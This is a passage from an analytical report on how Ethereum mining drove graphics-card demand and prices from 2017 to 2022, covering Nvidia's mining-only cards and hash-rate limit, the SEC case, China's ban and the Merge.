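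Other errors could make the hash-rate estimate too low. A new card that replaced a 4 GB card, which by then was too small for mining, added little or nothing to the total hash rate. The hash-rate figures also differ by up to 8% between websites, and 8% of 470 TH/s is a fifth of the growth since November.

Still, 2.5 million new cards is probably too high an estimate. It would be almost 90% of the 2.8 million high-end and midrange cards in Peddie's calculation, leaving very few for gamers. Old cards, cheaper cards and specialised machines must have supplied much of the growth. If they supplied half, miners bought about 1.2 million new cards in the quarter, or 10% of all cards shipped.

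### What miners spent

Nvidia published one set of figures for sales that came entirely from mining. In early 2021 it began selling Cryptocurrency Mining Processors, which are mining-only cards without display outputs. The table compares revenue from these cards with Nvidia's gaming revenue, which consists mostly of GeForce sales. The figures come from Nvidia's commentary for the year, its first-quarter results (Nvidia, 2021) and *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (Xing, 2025). The second quarter's gaming revenue is the annual total minus the other quarters.

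| Quarter of fiscal 2022 | Mining-only cards | Gaming revenue | Mining-only cards as a share of gaming revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | $155 million | $2.76 billion | 5.6% |
| May to July 2021 | $266 million | $3.06 billion | 8.7% |
| August to October 2021 | $105 million | $3.22 billion | 3.3% |
| November 2021 to January 2022 | $24 million | $3.42 billion | 0.7% |
| Whole year | $550 million | $12.46 billion | 4.4% |

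Xing roughly estimates that miners bought 460,000 to 640,000 of these cards, by assuming different mixes of models and dividing the revenue by market prices. Nvidia would have received less than market price for each card, so the true number may be higher.

These sales are a very low minimum for what miners spent on Nvidia's products. The mining company Hut 8 paid $30 million for GPUs with a total of 1.6 TH/s, according to McDonald. At that price, $550 million buys about 29 TH/s. Between March 2021 and March 2022 the network grew by some 530 TH/s, to about 1,000 TH/s according to The Cryptonomist. Sales of mining-only cards also fell while mining grew. Nvidia forecast $400 million for the second quarter in its *NVDA Q1 2022 Earnings Call*, but it sold only $266 million and then less each quarter. Meanwhile the hash rate rose from a low of 465 TH/s in July 2021 to 747 TH/s in early November,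 according to The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021). Part of that rise came from Chinese miners restarting their machines, but miners were clearly not relying on Nvidia's mining-only cards.

Most of what miners bought from Nvidia was probably ordinary GeForce cards. Nvidia could not say how many they bought, because other companies sell most of the cards. In February 2021 it cited analysts' estimates that mining had contributed $100 million to $300 million to the previous quarter's revenue, equal to 4 to 12% of gaming revenue. A year later it still reported "limited visibility" into mining's effect on demand. US regulators penalised the company over its disclosures about an earlier mining boom.

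Bitpro Consulting, which buys and refurbishes mining hardware, made a much larger estimate. Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards in the last 18 months* reports that Bitpro put miners' spending on GPUs at $15 billion over 18 months, not counting gamers who also mined. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided this by the average 2021 card price of $1,056 to estimate that miners bought 14.2 million cards between October 2020 and March 2022.

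The hash rate shows that this is possible. Between the end of November 2020 and mid-March 2022, the network grew by about 715 TH/s, or 50 MH/s for each of 14.2 million cards, which is slightly less than an RTX 3060 Ti produces. At $15 billion, that growth cost $21 per MH/s, a little more than the roughly $19 that Hut 8 paid and the $17 to $19 that resellers charged in mid-2021. But both calculations assume that nearly all of the growth came from newly bought cards. Old cards and specialised machines supplied some of it, so $15 billion is more likely too high than too low.

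Here too, the percentage depends on which GPUs are counted. About 73.6 million desktop graphics cards shipped in those six quarters, so 14.2 million is 19% of them. Tom's Hardware assumes that laptops used the same number of separate GPUs, and gets 10% of the combined total. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) write in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* that miners bought "at least 10%" of all GPUs, but they cite the Tom's Hardware article, so this is not an independent estimate.

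### Whether card prices followed ether

Two studies compare graphics-card prices with the price of ether to examine how much mining raised card prices. Miners' share of the cards does not measure that effect.

Wilson used daily average prices of new Nvidia-made cards on the resale site StockX from 3 June to 1 September 2021. For each of four cards, Wilson compared 90 daily price changes with the same day's change in ether, then repeated the test with 184 days of data up to 4 December. The table gives the change in a card's price that went with a 1% rise in ether:

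| Card | June to September 2021 | June to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | 0.22% (significant) | 0.15% (significant) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 0.19% (significant) | 0.03% |
| RTX 3090 | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| RTX 3070 | 0.05% | 0.03% |

"Significant" here means that chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 5% of the time. On a day when ether rose by 10%, the price of an RTX 3080 selling for $1,661 would typically have risen by about $36.

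The two significant links are for the cards with the cheapest hash rate, as Wilson expected. But the results are not precise enough to show that the cards differed. Wilson's figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about 0.07 to 0.36 for the RTX 3080 and −0.15 to 0.26 for the RTX 3070, so the true effect could have been the same for both. The HiveOS data show that miners did buy the RTX 3070.

The effect is also much weaker than Wilson's model predicts. If a card is worth what it will earn, and miners expect ether to stay at today's price, a 1% rise in ether should raise the card's price by 1%. Even the upper end of the margin of error for the RTX 3080 is well below 1%. Resellers may have adjusted prices slowly, miners may not have expected each day's change in ether to last, or other buyers may have set the price much of the time.

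Changes in ether's price explain less than 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price, and about 3% for the RTX 3060 Ti. Mining could still have been responsible for more than 8% of the price itself, because steady buying by miners could have kept a card $900 above its list price for months without making its price rise and fall with ether's from day to day.

Wilson suggests that the link weakened after September because the end of mining was getting closer. For the RTX 3080, the drop from 0.22 to 0.15 is small enough to be chance. The RTX 3060 Ti's drop is harder to attribute to chance, but Nvidia had also begun replacing that card with a version that mined Ethereum at half speed, which could also have weakened the link.

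Torres-González (2025), in *Analyzing the correlation between the cryptocurrency market and the computational market*, looked for a longer-term connection. The study covers one card, AMD's RX 6700 XT, on Amazon's American, German and Japanese sites from April 2021 to April 2022. It tests for cointegration, in which two prices may each drift but tend to return to a stable relationship with each other.

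| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run change in card price for a 1% rise in ether | 0.31% | 0.33% | 0.60% |
| Share of price variation explained by ether and a time trend | 50% | 18% | 34% |
| Card price change if ether halves | −19% | −21% | −34% |
| Share of a gap from the long-run relationship that closes each day | 8% | 14% | 11% |

The last two rows are derived from the study's coefficients. Within a single day, ether had no significant effect in any of the three countries. This does not necessarily conflict with Wilson's results, because shops on Amazon may change their prices more slowly than traders on StockX.

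However, the statistical evidence for a stable relationship is weak. The method requires that neither price tends to return to a normal level, but Torres-González's own tests indicate that German and Japanese card prices did. The American prices met this requirement, but their test result of −3.2 passes only the ordinary threshold of −2.87. Because the relationship has to be estimated from the same data, the standard threshold is about −3.34, which the American result narrowly misses.

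If the price of ether had stayed constant, the American card would have become about 35% cheaper over the year. Growing supply could explain this, and so could miners' expectation that Ethereum would soon stop paying them.

Neither study can show that ether caused the changes in card prices. Low interest rates or government payments to households, for example, could have encouraged people to buy both cryptocurrency and gaming hardware. The Economist's observation that prices moved in lockstep has the same problem, since any two prices that rise sharply in the same months will look closely connected.

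### When Chinese miners switched off

China's crackdown on mining offers better evidence because graphics-card prices did not prompt it. After a State Council statement on 21 May 2021, cities and provinces told miners to shut down. Ethereum's hash rate had fallen 20% by late June, and card prices had cooled, according to The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate sinks 20% after China's mining shutdown orders* (2021).

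The size of the price drop is uncertain, but comparing Tom's Hardware's eBay averages from early May with Wilson's StockX averages for June to August gives a rough idea:

| Card | eBay, 28 April to 12 May | StockX, June to August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $3,140 | $2,308 | −26% |
| RTX 3080 | $2,235 | $1,661 | −26% |
| RTX 3070 | $1,421 | $1,103 | −22% |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $1,416 | $1,027 | −27% |

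The two sites sold somewhat different versions of the cards, so part of the change may not be real. The price of ether had also fallen by about a third from its May peak by the time Peddie wrote in June, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of the Chinese orders, but both events reduced what miners were willing to pay for cards. Card prices fell by about a quarter within weeks, faster than factories could have increased output, which is good evidence that miners had been holding prices up. The cards still cost 1.5 to 2.6 times their list prices, and miners caused part of that remaining markup too, because many outside China were still buying.

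### How many cards were left for everyone else

Shipment figures show that the pandemic mattered as well. According to Dow, 11.8 million cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, up 24.4% from about 9.5 million a year earlier. If miners took 700,000, other buyers received 11.1 million, 17% more than all buyers had received a year earlier. If miners took 2.5 million, other buyers received 9.3 million, almost as many as the earlier total.

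That should have been roughly enough if demand had stayed at its 2020 level. Prices could double only because gamers, home workers or resellers also wanted many more cards than a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic had already disrupted production in early 2020 and the totals include cheap cards that miners did not want. Miners mostly bought the faster cards, so other buyers may well have received fewer of those than in a normal year.

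## How Nvidia and AMD responded

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD made more graphics cards during the shortage, but not enough to supply both miners and everyone else. Factories had little spare capacity, and Nvidia had seen miners suddenly stop buying in 2018. In 2021 Nvidia tried instead to sell separate products to miners and gamers, while AMD chose not to restrict mining on its cards.

### The risk of making more cards

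Nvidia had to commit to orders six months to a year before the cards reached shops. The number of gamers was unlikely to change much in that time, but the price of ether could halve within weeks, and Ethereum's developers planned to end mining.

Miners also sell their cards when they quit. Take again the imaginary market in which 100 people a month buy a card at $500 and every $50 price cut attracts ten more. The table shows the price after the miners have left, if buyers treat a used card as equal to a new one:

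| New cards per month | Used mining cards per month | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | $500 |
| 100 | 40 | $300 |
| 140 | None | $300 |
| 140 | 40 | $100 |

A manufacturer that had expanded to serve 40 miners a month would be in the last row until it could cut production. The reward for this risk was small. According to Peddie, resellers and speculators kept the markups, so Nvidia earned only its usual profit on an extra card but could lose the full cost of making one that didn't sell.

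### The glut of 2018

Ether rose from less than $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Miners bought large numbers of Nvidia's GeForce cards. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that companies further down the supply chain ordered more than they needed so that they would get enough.

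Cryptocurrency prices weakened in the spring of 2018, and the extra cards went unsold. In August Nvidia said it expected no more revenue from miners. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reassured analysts about the unsold stock. "We are the masters at managing our channel," he said, referring to the distributors and shops that sell Nvidia's cards. In November Nvidia forecast revenue of about $2.7 billion for the quarter to January 2019, compared with the $3.4 billion analysts had expected. It also planned to suspend production of some parts so that existing stock could sell, according to Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*. Nvidia's share price fell 28.5% in two trading days.

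The quarter turned out even worse. Revenue fell 24% from a year earlier to $2.21 billion, and gaming revenue fell 45% to $954 million, finance chief Colette Kress reported on the *NVDA Q4 2019 Earnings Call*. Operating income fell 73%, according to *NVIDIA Earnings Report Q4 2019* (Howse, 2019). Most of the damage came from lost sales, because shops that already had months of stock did not need to order more. Nvidia wrote off only $57 million of older chips and components.

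Mining explains only part of the fall. Nvidia's November forecast already allowed for the leftover cards, and when the company cut that forecast by another $500 million in January, Nvidia (2019) attributed the change to weaker-than-expected gaming and data-centre sales. Revenue came in about $1.2 billion below what analysts had expected before November, and the mining glut probably accounts for no more than the first $700 million of that. The glut showed that mistaking miners for lasting customers could be expensive, but it did not threaten Nvidia's survival, and revenue for the full year still rose 21% to $11.72 billion.

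### What Nvidia did not tell investors

The SEC's order concerns the boom before the glut, when Nvidia's gaming revenue rose year over year by 52% in the quarter from May to July 2017 and by 25% in the following quarter. The SEC found that Nvidia had information showing that mining was a significant cause. Sales staff, especially in China, reported that miners were driving up demand for gaming cards, and employees' own estimates supported this. Nvidia left this information out of its reports for both quarters.

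The reports did describe mining's effect on Nvidia's sales to computer makers. That category included its first mining-only cards, which it launched in 2017, partly to protect gamers' supply. The SEC concluded that by describing mining's effect on that category but not on gaming, Nvidia gave the false impression that its gaming growth owed little to miners. The company disclosed the connection between mining and gaming sales in its annual report in February 2018.

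The SEC (2022) announced on 6 May 2022 that Nvidia had agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty equalled about five hours of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2018. The rules in question cover negligence as well as deliberate deception, and the SEC did not find that Nvidia intended to deceive anyone.

Shareholders made stronger accusations against Nvidia and Huang in a lawsuit filed in December 2018. In August 2017 Huang had told analysts that mining-only cards brought in about $150 million in a quarter and met "the large majority" of miners' demand. The shareholders alleged that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's mining revenue came from GeForce cards, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026).

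The district court dismissed the case in 2021, but an appeals court revived it in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Nvidia's appeal, then dropped it in December 2024 without deciding it. In March 2026 the district court let the suit proceed on behalf of everyone who bought Nvidia shares between 10 August 2017 and 15 November 2018. The two sides filed a proposed $290 million settlement on 24 November 2026, according to the shareholders' law firm, BLB&G (*In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*).

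Nvidia denies wrongdoing and says its insurers will pay most of the money, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026). The judge still has to approve the deal, and the first hearing is set for 4 February 2027, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit* (2026). If the settlement goes through, no court will decide how much of the gaming boom came from miners.

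### One product for gamers, another for miners

A company can often gain by treating two groups of customers differently, but only if it can keep one group from buying what is meant for the other. A cinema can sell students cheap tickets because it checks student cards at the door. Without that check, students could resell their tickets to anyone, and nobody would pay full price. Similarly, a special price or reserved supply of graphics cards helps gamers only if miners cannot buy those cards too.

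Shops could not tell miners from gamers, so Nvidia tried to get each group to choose a different product by offering a graphics card that mined badly and a mining card that could not display games. It announced both on 18 February 2021. Wuebbling wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that Nvidia's software would recognise Ethereum mining on the new graphics card, the RTX 3060, and cut the mining speed by about half. The card went on sale a week later at a list price of $329.

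Later in 2021 Nvidia extended the limit, which it called Lite Hash Rate, to new batches of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080. Smith and Cutress (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that Nvidia could not slow down cards people already owned, because the owners could keep using the old software.

Halving a card's mining speed lowers what a miner will pay for it, but not necessarily enough to stop miners from buying it. The table uses September 2021 earnings to estimate what an RTX 3080 would earn at different mining speeds. The last column shows the most a miner could pay and still earn the money back in 148 days, which is how long a full-speed card bought at that summer's street price would take to pay for itself.

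| Mining speed | Earnings per day after electricity | Payback at list price | Price for a 148-day payback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $11.20 | 62 days | $1,661 |
| 70% | $7.68 | 91 days | $1,140 |
| 50% | $5.33 | 131 days | $790 |

Even at half speed, the card was worth more to this miner than its $699 list price, so the limit alone could not have brought prices back to list while mining paid this well.

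Miners also got around the limit. In March 2021, less than a month after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia accidentally released software without it. The company withdrew that version, but miners had already copied it, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum*. Later that year, publicly available mining software brought other limited cards back to almost 70% of full speed, and miners could reach full speed before the Merge. Nvidia removed the limit in October 2022, a few weeks after mining on Ethereum ended, without mentioning the change in the release notes.

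The limit affected prices for a time. TechPowerUp reported that in early 2022 a new RTX 3080 with the limit cost about $1,500 from resellers, while used ones without it started at around $1,900. Used cards normally cost less than new ones, so some buyers evidently paid at least $400 extra for full mining speed. Gamers could avoid that extra cost, but they still paid more than twice the list price.

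### Mining-only cards

Nvidia's second product was the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor, or CMP. It had no display outputs, which improved airflow, so miners could pack the cards closer together, and made the cards useless for ordinary gaming. Selling miners a separate card let Nvidia charge them whatever they would pay without raising GeForce prices, and gave it more control over how many cards miners and gamers each received. Smith and Cutress also saw an advantage for Nvidia after the boom, because miners would not be able to sell these cards to gamers in competition with new GeForce cards.

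This was a drawback for miners. The 90HX, the fastest of the first four models, mined at 86 MH/s and would have earned about $9.56 a day after electricity in September 2021. A miner who bought an RTX 3080 at the street price and later resold it at list price could break even in 86 days. To break even as quickly on a 90HX with no resale value, a miner could have paid at most about $820 for it. This may help explain why sales of mining-only cards fell after July 2021 even though mining continued to grow.

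Gamers worried instead that Nvidia might be making mining cards with chips that could have gone into graphics cards. Wuebbling denied this, writing that the CMP chips did not meet GeForce specifications and so did not reduce the supply of graphics cards for gamers. This is plausible, since chip factories always produce some faulty chips. Smith and Cutress thought Nvidia might be using existing chips with faulty display circuits, but might also have had some made specially. They did not expect the new line to improve the supply of graphics cards.

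Nvidia's answer is hard to check because Nvidia sets the GeForce specifications itself. Chip companies routinely switch off the faulty parts of a chip and sell it in a cheaper model. The RTX 3080, for example, uses the same type of GPU as the RTX 3090 with more of it switched off. A chip that was not good enough for an RTX 3080 might still have worked in a lower-end graphics card. Three of the first four CMP cards used GPUs from Nvidia's previous generation, so they did not use up factory capacity for the RTX 30 series, but the fourth, the 90HX, used the same type of GPU as the RTX 3080.

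Even a card built with a chip that was unfit for graphics needed other scarce parts. The 90HX has 10 GB of memory, as much as an RTX 3080, and also needs voltage regulators and a circuit board. Wuebbling's argument does not cover these parts.

By Xing's estimate, however, the mining-only cards amounted to only about 1% of the roughly 49 million desktop graphics cards that manufacturers shipped in a year. If Nvidia had turned them all into GeForce cards, the shortage would have eased very little, and miners would have bought some of the extra cards anyway.

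### Why AMD did not limit mining

In March 2021 Nish Neelalojanan, a product manager at AMD, told PC Gamer that the company would not block mining or any other kind of work on its cards. Neelalojanan argued that the cards' design already made them less suitable for mining. AMD's RX 6000 cards had a narrower connection to their main memory than Nvidia's fastest cards, and made up for it with a small amount of very fast memory on the GPU itself, 128 MB in the larger models. Games reuse much of their data, so they can often read it from this fast memory. Ethash reads its table at random, and 128 MB holds only about 3% of that table.

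The mining speeds support this argument. In the Tom's Hardware tests, the RX 6900 XT, one of AMD's most expensive cards, mined 31% more slowly than the RTX 3080. AMD also did not have to stop miners from bypassing a software limit, as Nvidia tried and failed to do, and its customers did not have to worry that the software would misidentify their work as mining.

AMD also had a commercial reason not to restrict mining, because it made money from sales to miners. Some of its partners made mining-only cards. Sapphire's GPRO X080 had no display outputs and could mine at 41.6 MH/s on 93 watts, according to datasheets that TechPowerUp described. The site wrote that Sapphire was keeping quiet about its mining cards to avoid a backlash from customers who could not find a graphics card.

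AMD's policy does not seem to have made its cards unusually expensive. In the spring of 2022, AMD cards in Germany and Austria sold for an average of 12% above list price, compared with 19% for Nvidia's. Ether's price had fallen by then, and AMD's cards were slower at mining to begin with, so this comparison cannot show how much effect Nvidia's limit had.

### What this meant for machine-learning buyers

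The hash-rate limit helped people who bought cards for machine learning, to the extent that it kept miners away. Nvidia designed it to react to Ethereum mining, so a limited card could still train neural networks at full speed. In early 2022 a researcher could save $400 or more by buying a new RTX 3080 with the limit instead of a used one without it. The RTX 3060 was also useful to students because it had 12 GB of memory, more than the original RTX 3080, and its list price was less than half as much.

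The design also carried a risk for these buyers. In a comment below Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis warned that software cannot easily tell mining from other calculations on a GPU, and that Nvidia's detector might mistake other work for mining. He expected little harm, because few other programs used graphics cards for general calculation. The limit also left out the RTX 3090, the 24 GB card that many researchers wanted most. ITPro's *Nvidia settles cryptomining charges for $5.5 million* lists four models with the limit, and the RTX 3090 is not among them.

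One mining-only card, the CMP 170HX, used a reduced version of the GPU in the A100 AI accelerator, with 4,480 working cores instead of 6,912 and 8 GB of memory instead of 40 or 80. It mined at 165 MH/s, and TechPowerUp reported that the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips paid $5,000 for one. That is about $30 per MH/s, compared with the $17 to $19 that resellers charged for ordinary graphics cards in mid-2021. Many of these GPUs, with only 65% as many working cores as an A100, were probably too faulty to sell as A100s, so the card is unlikely to have taken many accelerators away from AI companies.

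Nvidia was already using a licence to separate AI companies from gamers. At the end of 2017 it had added the term to its GeForce software licence that forbids use in data centres. Like the hash-rate limit, the term is meant to stop buyers with more money to spend from using the cheaper product. AI companies had a strong incentive to use GeForce cards anyway, since an RTX 3090 trained an image classifier at more than half the speed of an A100. But Nvidia can enforce a contract against an established cloud provider, which has a reputation to protect and needs Nvidia's next chips, more easily than it can enforce a software lock against thousands of anonymous miners.

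In 2021, Nvidia was trying to drive miners away from cards that its own licence, through an exception for mining, allowed them to use in bulk.

The restriction helped small machine-learning users by discouraging large AI companies from buying GeForce cards in bulk, which left more for individuals. But it also discouraged cloud providers from renting those cards out. A student who could not find a graphics card in 2021 had to rent a more expensive data-centre GPU or use one of the small firms that offered GeForce cards despite the licence.

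## Ethereum's planned end to mining and the fall in card prices

Between December 2021 and early September 2022, the average price of an RTX 3080 on eBay fell by two-thirds. Mining on Ethereum ended on 15 September, and prices changed little afterwards. Miners had known for years that it would end, so they could stop buying cards and start selling them in advance. But ether also lost most of its value in 2022 and people bought fewer PCs, so the approaching end of mining explains only part of the fall.

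### Seven years of planning and delay

Ethereum's developers intended to leave proof of work almost from the start. In August 2015, shortly after the network opened, *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (Tual, 2015) described how they would force the switch. From block 200,000, about 17 days later, the software would add an exponentially growing amount to the difficulty of the mining puzzle. This increase became known as the difficulty bomb.

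Because the addition would grow exponentially, its effect would be hard to notice at first and then overwhelming. If it doubled every two weeks, for example, it would grow from 1% of the normal difficulty to 100% in about three months, and to 1,000% in less than two more. The network normally makes the puzzle easier when blocks arrive too slowly, but it could not keep up with growth that fast. Tual expected miners to notice nothing for about a year. Blocks would then arrive more and more slowly, and after another three or four months the network would reach an "Ice Age", with the puzzle too hard for anyone to solve.

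The difficulty bomb made it harder for miners to stop the change. They stood to lose their income, and nobody could force them to install new software because the network had no central owner. But the bomb would eventually make miners who kept the old software unable to produce blocks.

Tual's schedule implied a switch by about the end of 2016. In January of that year, Buterin (2016) wrote in *Ethereum Foundation Internal Update* that work on the next version of Ethereum, including its new consensus method, had started in earnest. The work took much longer than planned, and the developers had to keep postponing the bomb. The *Timeline of all Ethereum forks (2014 to present)* lists six delays, in October 2017, February 2019, January 2020, August 2021, December 2021 and June 2022. The updates that introduced the first two delays also cut miners' pay from five new coins per block to three, and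 then to two.

Meanwhile the developers built the replacement as a separate network, the Beacon Chain. Before it could start, holders had to make 16,384 deposits of 32 ether each, worth about $307 million in total at the launch-day price. The network started on 1 December 2020. For almost two years it tracked only its own validators and their balances, while miners continued to process Ethereum's transactions, according to *The Merge*. This let the developers test proof of stake without putting those transactions at risk.

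Wilson notes that in December 2021 the Ethereum Foundation still expected mining to end in the first or second quarter of 2022. That month's update delayed the difficulty bomb until June. Locke (2022) reported in *Ethereum developers will likely delay the 'difficulty bomb'* that in June, after a mostly successful trial on a test network, the developers decided to delay it again but said the timeline for the Merge had not changed. This last delay was 700,000 blocks, or about 100 days (Beiko, 2022, *Gray Glacier Upgrade Announcement*).

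The developers tied the Merge to an amount of mining work instead of a date. Each block added its difficulty to a running total, and mining would end when the total reached 58,750,000,000,000,000,000,000, roughly the number of guesses miners would have made since 2015. The Ethereum Foundation explained that the Merge would come sooner if miners added hardware and later if they switched it off. If a tenth of the hash rate had left on 24 August, a Merge due on 15 September would have slipped by two or three days. Miners reached the total at 06:42 UTC on 15 September, and validators produced the blocks after that.

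### What a card is worth when mining is about to end

To a miner, a card is worth what it will earn before mining stops, plus its resale value. On 2 September 2021 an RTX 3080 earned about $11.20 a day after electricity. If a miner expected mining to end on 31 March 2022, the last day of the first quarter, the most it made sense to pay for the card would have fallen as follows:

| Date of purchase | Days of mining left | Highest price, not counting resale value |
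|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2021 | 210 | $2,352 |
| 1 December 2021 | 120 | $1,344 |
| 30 January 2022 | 60 | $672 |
| 31 March 2022 | 0 | $0 |

The limit drops by $336 every 30 days, even if ether keeps its value and no new miners join. Resale value is likely to fall too, because many miners will want to sell at once.

The prospect of a delay raises the limit again. Suppose that on 1 December a miner thinks mining is equally likely to end in 120 days or in 300. The average is 210 days, so the card is worth $2,352, as much as in September. A cautious miner would pay less, because there is an even chance that the card would earn only $1,344. Still, the developers had been missing their deadlines since 2016, so betting on another delay was reasonable. Mining lasted 378 days from 2 September 2021. Some miners believed that the Merge would never happen, or that they could mine something else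 profitably afterwards, according to the blog post *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022).

By the end of 2021, lower earnings had made new cards a poor investment even if the Merge was long delayed. Tom's Hardware calculated that an RTX 3090 bought at December's average eBay price of $2,918 would take at least 486 days to pay for itself, which implies earnings of about $6 a day. The Merge came 258 days after the end of December. At a steady $6 a day, the buyer would have earned $1,548 by then and could have sold the card for about $897, losing $473. Actual earnings were lower, falling below $4 a day by the end of January.

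Miners seem to have done similar calculations. In April 2022 Joe Downie of NiceHash, a company that brokers mining power, told CoinDesk that miners were not really investing in new equipment. Downie thought most were waiting to buy second-hand cards from miners who would quit after the switch (*GPUs Get Cheaper as Ethereum’s Switch to Proof-of-Stake Gets Closer*, 2022).

Most existing miners kept mining, since a card they already owned still earned more than its electricity cost. Eight days before the Merge, Ethereum's hash rate was 874 TH/s. Kiffer and colleagues found that the pre-Merge rate was only 18.6% below the record set a few months earlier.

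### Card prices from late 2021 to early 2023

In the same April article, CoinDesk used Tom's Hardware's data to calculate that eBay asking prices for popular GPUs had fallen 37% since May 2021. Prices of ten major models fell by 7.4% in January 2022, 9.5% in February and 12% in March. These drops compound to about 26%, so prices fell only about 15% between May and the end of 2021.

The table shows the average eBay prices that Tom's Hardware recorded for three cards. The September figures come from its article *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge*.

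| Period | RTX 3070 | RTX 3080 | RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price at launch | $499 | $699 | $1,499 |
| December 2021 | $1,179 | $1,783 | $2,918 |
| May 2022 | $641 | $899 | $1,438 |
| June 2022 | $518 | $728 | $1,098 |
| August 2022 | $463 | $665 | $957 |
| 1 to 14 September 2022 | $430 | $609 | $897 |
| December 2022 | $397 | $616 | $867 |
| January 2023 | $397 | $588 | $817 |
| Share of the total fall that came before the Merge | 96% | 98% | 96% |

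About 70% of the fall in card prices had happened by May, two months before Ethereum's developers first proposed a September date for ending mining. The RTX 3090 was below its list price by June, and the other two cards were below theirs by August.

Prices in China also fell before the switch. *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to 'lowest level'*, an article by Cao in the South China Morning Post, quotes a Shanghai merchant who said that an RTX 3080 had dropped from about 8,000 yuan ($1,140) to 5,000 yuan in three months. That is a fall of 37.5%, compared with 16% on eBay between June and early September. A second merchant in the same market said that cheaper versions of the card had dropped by 1,000 to 2,000 yuan over two months. These individual sellers' recollections are less reliable than the eBay averages, but they agree on the direction and timing.

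Many people expected another steep drop once miners sold their cards. Harper forecast in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?* that prices would fall a further 15% to 50% by the end of 2022. None of the three cards in the table fell by 15%, even when measured from August.

Miners probably sold more cards after the Merge. Sales of the RTX 3080 on eBay rose from 29 a day in early September 2022 to 49 a day in January 2023, based on counts from Tom's Hardware, while its price fell by only 3%. Buyers were evidently willing to buy many more cards at about $600. Prices had already fallen in anticipation of the Merge, so the event itself had little further effect on them.

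### Separating the Merge from other causes

Ether's price fell more than card prices did. It dropped from about $4,700 at the start of December 2021 to $1,068 on 17 June 2022, when it was down 72% since the start of the year, according to Gordon (2022), in *The crash in crypto prices may be good news*. The collapse of the TerraUSD cryptocurrency and the troubles of the crypto lender Celsius, both unrelated to Ethereum's plans, contributed to that fall. Torres-González estimated that the price of an AMD card in the United States changed by 0.31% for every 1% change in ether's price. By that estimate, a 72% fall in ether would lower card prices by about a third, but the price of the RTX 3080 fell by 59% between December and June. The estimate is statistically weak, but it suggests that ether was a major cause of the fall in card prices, though not the only one.

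Card prices kept falling over the summer while ether rose 38%, from $1,069 on 30 June to $1,472 on the day of the Merge. Harper also found that card prices fell throughout the summer even as mining revenue recovered, and had heard from many miners who were selling their equipment early. The recovery in ether was worth little to card buyers because mining had only weeks left.

By a rough estimate, without the Merge and with 874 TH/s on the network, an RTX 3080 would have earned about 0.0015 ether a day from new coins. That was worth $2.27 in early September, or about $1.72 after electricity. At that rate, a $609 card would have taken 354 days to pay for itself, compared with 148 days at the much higher prices of summer 2021. Low earnings alone would therefore have put off many miners, and the Merge removed the remaining reason to buy cards.

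China's 2021 mining ban had a large effect on card prices, but mostly before 2022. Harper reports that the price of the RTX 3080 fell by 11% in June 2021 and 16% in July. By December the card cost slightly more than it had in August, so the ban cannot have been the main cause of the 2022 fall. The ban may still have added to the supply of used cards that year. A reseller in China told CoinDesk in April 2022 that only 20% to 30% of the country's mining equipment had been sold since the crackdown.

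Ordinary demand was weakening too. Tristan Gerra, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told CoinDesk that slowing consumer demand in China and Europe had left sellers with excess stock. One of the Shanghai merchants said nobody was buying new computers because of the coronavirus. On eBay, sales of the RTX 3080 fell from 48 a day in December 2021 to 38 a day in June 2022, even though the price had more than halved. If the price had fallen mainly because more used cards were for sale, sales should have risen. Some eBay buyers had probably gone back to ordinary shops, which had cards in stock again.

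Nvidia and AMD were also about to launch faster cards. Prices of existing models usually fall before a new generation arrives, as shops clear stock and owners sell to upgrade. Nvidia's RTX 3090 Ti, which launched at $1,999 in early 2022, was selling new for $1,099 by September.

The cards that miners liked best fell furthest in price, although weak demand and new models should have affected most older cards in similar ways. AMD's RX 5700 XT, an older card popular with miners, cost 63% more on eBay than Nvidia's RTX 2060 in December 2021. By early September 2022 it cost 3% less than the RTX 2060, although it was still at least 30% faster in games. Tom's Hardware reported that the RX 5700 XT's price fell by 30% in June, during the crash in ether. It then fell by 21% between August and the two weeks before the Merge, while current-generation cards fell by an average of 6.9%. Some buyers may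 have avoided the card because they feared that miners had worn it out, but the timing suggests that miners were selling or no longer buying.

The fall in ether's price was probably the largest cause of the drop in card prices until June. The approaching Merge then kept miners from returning when ether recovered, while weak PC demand and the upcoming release of new cards pushed card prices down further. The data are not sufficient to calculate each cause's share of the drop, partly because miners had been expecting the Merge throughout the period.

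### Nvidia's unsold stock

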